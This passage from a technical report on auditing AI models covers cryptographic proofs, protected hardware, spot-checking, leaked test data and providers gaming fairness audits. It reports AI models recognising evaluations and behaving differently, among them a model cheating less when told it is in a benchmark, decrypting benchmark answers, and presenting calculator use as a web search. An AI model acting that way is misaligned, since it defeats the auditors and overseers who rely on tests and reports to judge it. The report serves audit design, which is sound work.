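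Leaving out physical attacks is a serious limitation when the developer being audited owns the data centre, because it has unlimited access to the machine. An auditor could reduce the risk by running the test in someone else's data centre. Uddin and colleagues mention earlier attacks on this kind of hardware, Foreshadow and Plundervolt, which broke the protection of Intel's SGX. PAL\*M still uses an SGX program to sign its reports. Song adds that the approach ties developers to particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

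### Spot-checking the developer's results

Sometimes running the model is easy but judging its answers takes a lot of work, for example when people have to decide whether each answer is harmful. The developer can do most of the judging, and the auditor can recheck a random sample of the judgments.

Suppose an auditor chooses 10,000 prompts and the developer returns a list that marks 97 per cent of the model's answers as harmless. If the true figure is 95 per cent, at least 2 per cent of the entries are false, and 150 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one of them. Without the list, the auditor would need to judge about 1,000 answers to distinguish 95 from 97 per cent with the same reliability.

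*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) shows that, in general, detecting a claim that is off by a gap g takes about 1/g evaluations by the auditor and about 1/g² by the developer, so halving the gap doubles the auditor's work and quadruples the developer's. The paper also proves that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better.

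Even with this method, an auditor checking a claim about ordinary use needs a fresh random sample of about 1/g² prompts from that use. For example, about 9,600 random prompts are enough to estimate any rate to within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. The developer can help judge the sample but cannot help show that it is representative. If its claim is 2 points too high and sampling error explains at most 1 point of that, at least 1 per cent of the entries in the developer's list are false, and 299 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Each step has a 5 per cent chance of error, so the auditor can be at least 90 per cent confident overall.

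Synthetic data are an exception. If a public program generates the prompts from a random seed, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g of them. The parties could take the seed from a lottery draw held after the developer has fixed the model. The developer then evaluates the model once, and any number of auditors can check the results. The results apply only to the generated prompts, so somebody has to show separately that these resemble real ones.

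Honest people can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Let κ be the average disagreement between the developer's judgements and the auditor's. The protocol works only if the gap g is more than 2κ, and the auditor then needs about g/(g − 2κ)² evaluations. For a gap of 10 points and a disagreement of 3 points, that is about six times as many as with perfect agreement. Detecting a gap of 2 points requires an average disagreement of less than 1 point, which is a demanding standard for judgements about harm.

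The developer must submit the whole list before learning which entries the auditor will check. Song's system shows what it costs to relax this rule. There, a hash of the developer's own messages can select the samples, so a dishonest developer can change something trivial and try again until the selection is favourable. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half of the computation is wrong, the number of samples k must satisfy

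2⁶⁴ × 0.5^k ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰,

so k has to be at least 104. An auditor who chose the samples afterwards would need only five for 95 per cent confidence.

### Cost, secrecy and trust

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Protected hardware | Spot-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost | Tens of times the original computation for large models | From about 1% extra time for fine-tuning to three times as long for a single answer | About 1/g² evaluations |
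| Auditor's cost | Usually under a minute of computing | Checking signatures and hashes | About 1/g evaluations, plus about 1/g² fresh samples |
| What the auditor sees | The result and a commitment | The result and hashes | The answers to the prompts |
| What the auditor has to trust | The cryptography and the circuit | The chip makers, the physical security of the machine and the software that ran | That the developer does not change the model during the audit |

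Uddin and colleagues regard the choice between proofs and protected hardware as a policy decision. Hardware is faster and easier to use, while proofs do not depend on a chip maker. A regulator who suspects a lender of cheating has good reason to ask for a proof, especially if the model is small. Hardware is more practical for checking a claim about how a developer trained a large language model.

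Auditors can also combine the methods. Spot-checking assumes that the model stays the same, but a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof for each checked answer would remove that assumption. If the prompts were 1,024 tokens long and the answers one token, FlashProve could prove 150 answers in about 23 minutes on one GPU. Proving all 10,000 answers would take about 26 hours.

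## When does an audit result hold for the deployed system?

A zero-knowledge proof or an attestation can establish what score a model got in an audit, but customers need to know how the system will treat them afterwards. Even if the users and their data stay the same, the result carries over only if four conditions hold:

- The developer fixed the model before learning anything about the test data.
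- Customers use the same model that the auditor tested.
- The model behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- The developer has not since changed the system in a way that the audit does not cover.

### Test data that the developer has already seen

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes an attack in which a dishonest developer knows the audit data in advance and prepares the training data accordingly. The resulting model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and below 30 per cent on fresh data from the same distribution. In a parity audit, the gap between groups was close to 0 on the audit data and close to 1, the largest possible, on other data. The cryptography does not detect this attack, because the developer did commit to that model, train it as stated and run it on the audit data.

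The main experiments used decision trees on standard datasets, such as those on employment and credit. Preliminary results suggest that the problem extends to neural networks. The deception still worked when the developer knew only a small part of the audit data, and common statistical tests comparing training data with audit data did not detect it.

The researchers also examined nine published schemes for certifying secret models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six had no protection. The other three did not specify when the developer sees the audit data, but suggested using public datasets, which any developer can study beforehand.

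Test data can also leak even when the developer is honest. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where a model recognised a public benchmark during the test and decrypted the answers.

### Why committing first works

The repair is to have the developer commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test data, as in the accuracy audit by Kang and colleagues described earlier. Suppose a lender claims that its model is wrong about at most 5 per cent of applicants. The auditor waits for the commitment, draws 10,000 fresh cases and passes the model if it gets at most 7 per cent of them wrong. If the true error rate were 9 per cent, the chance of passing would be at most

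e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = e^(−8), or about 0.03 per cent,

where 0.02 is the distance between the true rate and the pass mark. A model that meets the 5 per cent claim has an equally small chance of failing. A pass therefore shows that the error rate is below 9 per cent, not that it is below 5. With 40,000 cases, the auditor can lower the pass mark to 6 per cent and conclude that the true rate is below 7.

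This calculation treats the number of errors as random, which is correct only if the developer fixed the model before seeing the cases. A developer who sees the cases first can look for a model that happens to be right about those 10,000 people, regardless of how accurate it is for everyone else.

Having the auditor draw a fresh test set does not fix the problem for every property. A proof that a developer trained a model with differential privacy depends on the training data, which the developer supplies, so the auditor cannot substitute fresh data. The researchers suggest having each person sign their own record, but leave an efficient version of this to future work.

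### What it costs to reuse a test set

The developer has to run the committed model on the test data and so sees every case. The next version of the model therefore needs a new test set. At 10,000 cases per audit, quarterly audits take 40,000 labelled cases a year.

An auditor who holds the model can run the tests privately and reuse the data, but the developer still learns something from each result. Ten pass-or-fail results have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a developer could plan a different next model for each. The chance that at least one of those models has a true error rate of 9 per cent and still passes could be as high as 1,024 times the roughly 0.03 per cent chance for a single model, or about 34 per cent. To bring that chance back to 0.03 per cent, the auditor would need about 18,700 cases from the start, or roughly 870 more for each result. Exact scores reveal more than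 pass-or-fail results. A score on 10,000 cases has 10,001 possible values, so publishing even one removes this guarantee for the next version. These figures assume the developer exploits every result as fully as possible.

### Tying each answer to the audited model

After a successful audit, the auditor can sign and publish the commitment to the model. The provider then sends each customer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced their answer. If the provider has switched to another model, it cannot produce a valid proof.

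Proving that an answer came from the audited model takes seconds for a small lending model. For a language model, Solberg's Sable can do this for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, so a service with a million such requests a day would spend $64,000 a day to prove every answer. An auditor could instead demand proofs for 299 answers drawn at random from those that customers have already received. This would cost about $19 and have a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, as long as the provider doesn't know in advance which answers the auditor will pick.

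Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much can go wrong without such a check. They consider a company that passes a parity audit and then deploys a different model, which has to agree with the audited one only on the cases the auditor saw. Suppose a lender has 5,000 applicants in each of two groups and approves 30 per cent of group A and 27 per cent of group B. It can widen the gap by approving the 3,500 people it refused in group A and refusing the 1,350 it approved in group B, which makes 4,850 decisions. An audit of 1,000 cases protects at most 1,000 of them. The gap can therefore still grow by

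(4,850 − 1,000) / 5,000 = 0.77, or 77 percentage points.

This is a worst case, because it assumes the lender can change each decision independently. In experiments with ordinary classifiers, the gap grew less than the theory allows, and larger audits reduced the growth further but did not eliminate it.

### How companies can game a parity audit

A company can also keep the same model and give the auditor false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum number of false answers needed to hide a gap between two groups that exceeds the audit's tolerance. That number is the excess multiplied by the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 200 people in each group, a company can hide an excess of one percentage point by changing two of its 400 answers.

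Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to find scam adverts in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. As a result, the regulators' searches made the platform look better than it was.

To detect altered answers, the auditor can include check questions whose true answers it already knows, for example from using the product as an ordinary customer. But if the company changes only two of 400 answers, the chance that 50 check questions cover at least one of them is 23 per cent.

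Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which of its answers the auditor reads. The company answers 2,000 questions and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads 400 of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone look up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. A lookup takes about a millisecond in a small database, and the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit.

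To reduce the gap by one point across all 2,000 answers, the company has to change ten of them, the same proportion as two in 400. But this only brings the gap down to the limit, so the gap in a random sample of 400 would still exceed it about half the time. To pass reliably, the company has to push the gap well below the limit, which takes more false answers and makes the company easier to catch.

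In calculations for datasets on credit, criminal justice and hate speech, this design often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The calculations assume that the company gives enough false answers to pass, but it might pass with fewer, which would make the benefit smaller. Detection is still difficult for small groups because hiding a gap takes few changes. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8 per cent, detection was very unlikely even with 50 check questions.

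Sometimes the company chooses the data for the audit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) found that a company can pick a sample that makes its selection-rate ratio look better than it is and still passes statistical tests of whether the sample represents the full dataset. The auditor should therefore have access to the full data and draw the sample. Larger samples also make a biased selection easier to detect.

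### Models that recognise tests

Commitments and hidden samples do not help if the model behaves differently in tests. Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify records of conversations and coding sessions as tests or real use. Their ROC-AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three leading companies scored higher than its predecessors. The scores depend on which records are used, partly because models are more likely to classify some other models' writing as coming from a test.

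Standard tests can be easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour in several groups of tests. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records in every group as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggests that it recognised the tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

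*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

A model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and version 4.6 45.5 per cent. But version 4.5 raised the subject unprompted in 11.0 per cent of tests, and version 4.6 in only 2.3 per cent. Researchers with access to a model's internal values can search them for signs of recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such signs in all six models it studied.

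### Does recognising a test change the result?

Telling a model that it is being tested can change an audit result a great deal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57 against 53 per cent). This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

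Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was measuring substantially raised or lowered its success rate, depending on whether the description was correct.

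An auditor therefore needs to know how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, and in which direction, but developers do not always report this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. According to cheema, the report gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

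Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of an auditor's tests and always behaves well in those. If the auditor runs 299 tests without a failure, only about three show how the model behaves when it treats the situation as real. The usual conclusion, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, then applies only to tests, and the failure rate in real use could be anything up to 100 per cent. The auditor would need about 29,900 tests to get 299 that the model did not recognise. The problem may be smaller for real models, since a model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily act on it. A developer who bases a claim on such tests should still report how often the model recognises them, as Li and colleagues recommend.

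### Testing on real conversations

Williams and colleagues built tests from real conversations, which kept models from recognizing most of them as tests. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12 per cent of these simulated cases as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

Williams and colleagues used the method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. Forecasts across several models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator and present this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large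 errors to differences between the simulated and the real software environment.

Like other random tests, the method can miss rare failures. Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat. The method's forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data.

### Which changes call for a new audit?

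A commitment covers one exact set of parameters, so retraining, fine-tuning or quantising the model requires a new commitment. The developer can also change a system's behaviour without changing the parameters. For example, a lender can move the cut-off for approving loans, and a chatbot company can change its filters or the system prompt (the instructions that the model receives before each conversation). A claim should list these components, and a new audit should follow if any of them changes, or if the users or their data change beyond the range that the claim allows. A robustness claim based on failed attacks should also be audited again when someone publishes a stronger attack.

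Repeating an audit only when a new model is released is not enough. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of the variation within a model. For the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates varied most, the differences between models were larger.

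Each new audit also adds a chance of error. Suppose a developer updates a system monthly and claims that the failure rate stayed below 1 per cent in all 12 versions. For 95 per cent confidence in the whole claim, the auditor divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the versions. Each version then needs 546 tests without a failure instead of 299, for a total of 6,552 over the year.

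Repeating the earlier example every month would take about 115,000 fresh prompts and 3,600 checks by the auditor a year, even if the developer did most of the judging, as in the spot-checks of Couteau and colleagues.

### Checking continuously

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) calls one-time audits inherently limited, because a platform can change its model as soon as the audit ends. The alternative is to keep checking the decisions that real customers receive. Two of the nine schemes examined in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* work this way, and one of them produces proofs of fairness for the data the deployed model receives.

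When an auditor checks real decisions, the company cannot save its good answers for the audit, and the model has no separate test to detect. But the proofs cover only decisions already made, so they cannot protect the people who received those decisions. A developer who expects serious harm from a bad update still has to test it before release.

Parity is well suited to continuous checks, because a lender can measure it without waiting for repayments, and the proofs take little compute for small models. The main constraint is the number of applicants. With 1,000 applicants a month from each group and approval rates near 30 per cent, a lender can measure each month's parity gap to within about 4 percentage points. Measuring it to within 1 point takes about 15,600 applicants per group, or nearly 16 months of data. If the lender updates its model every month, no version will be in use long enough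 to measure its gap that precisely.
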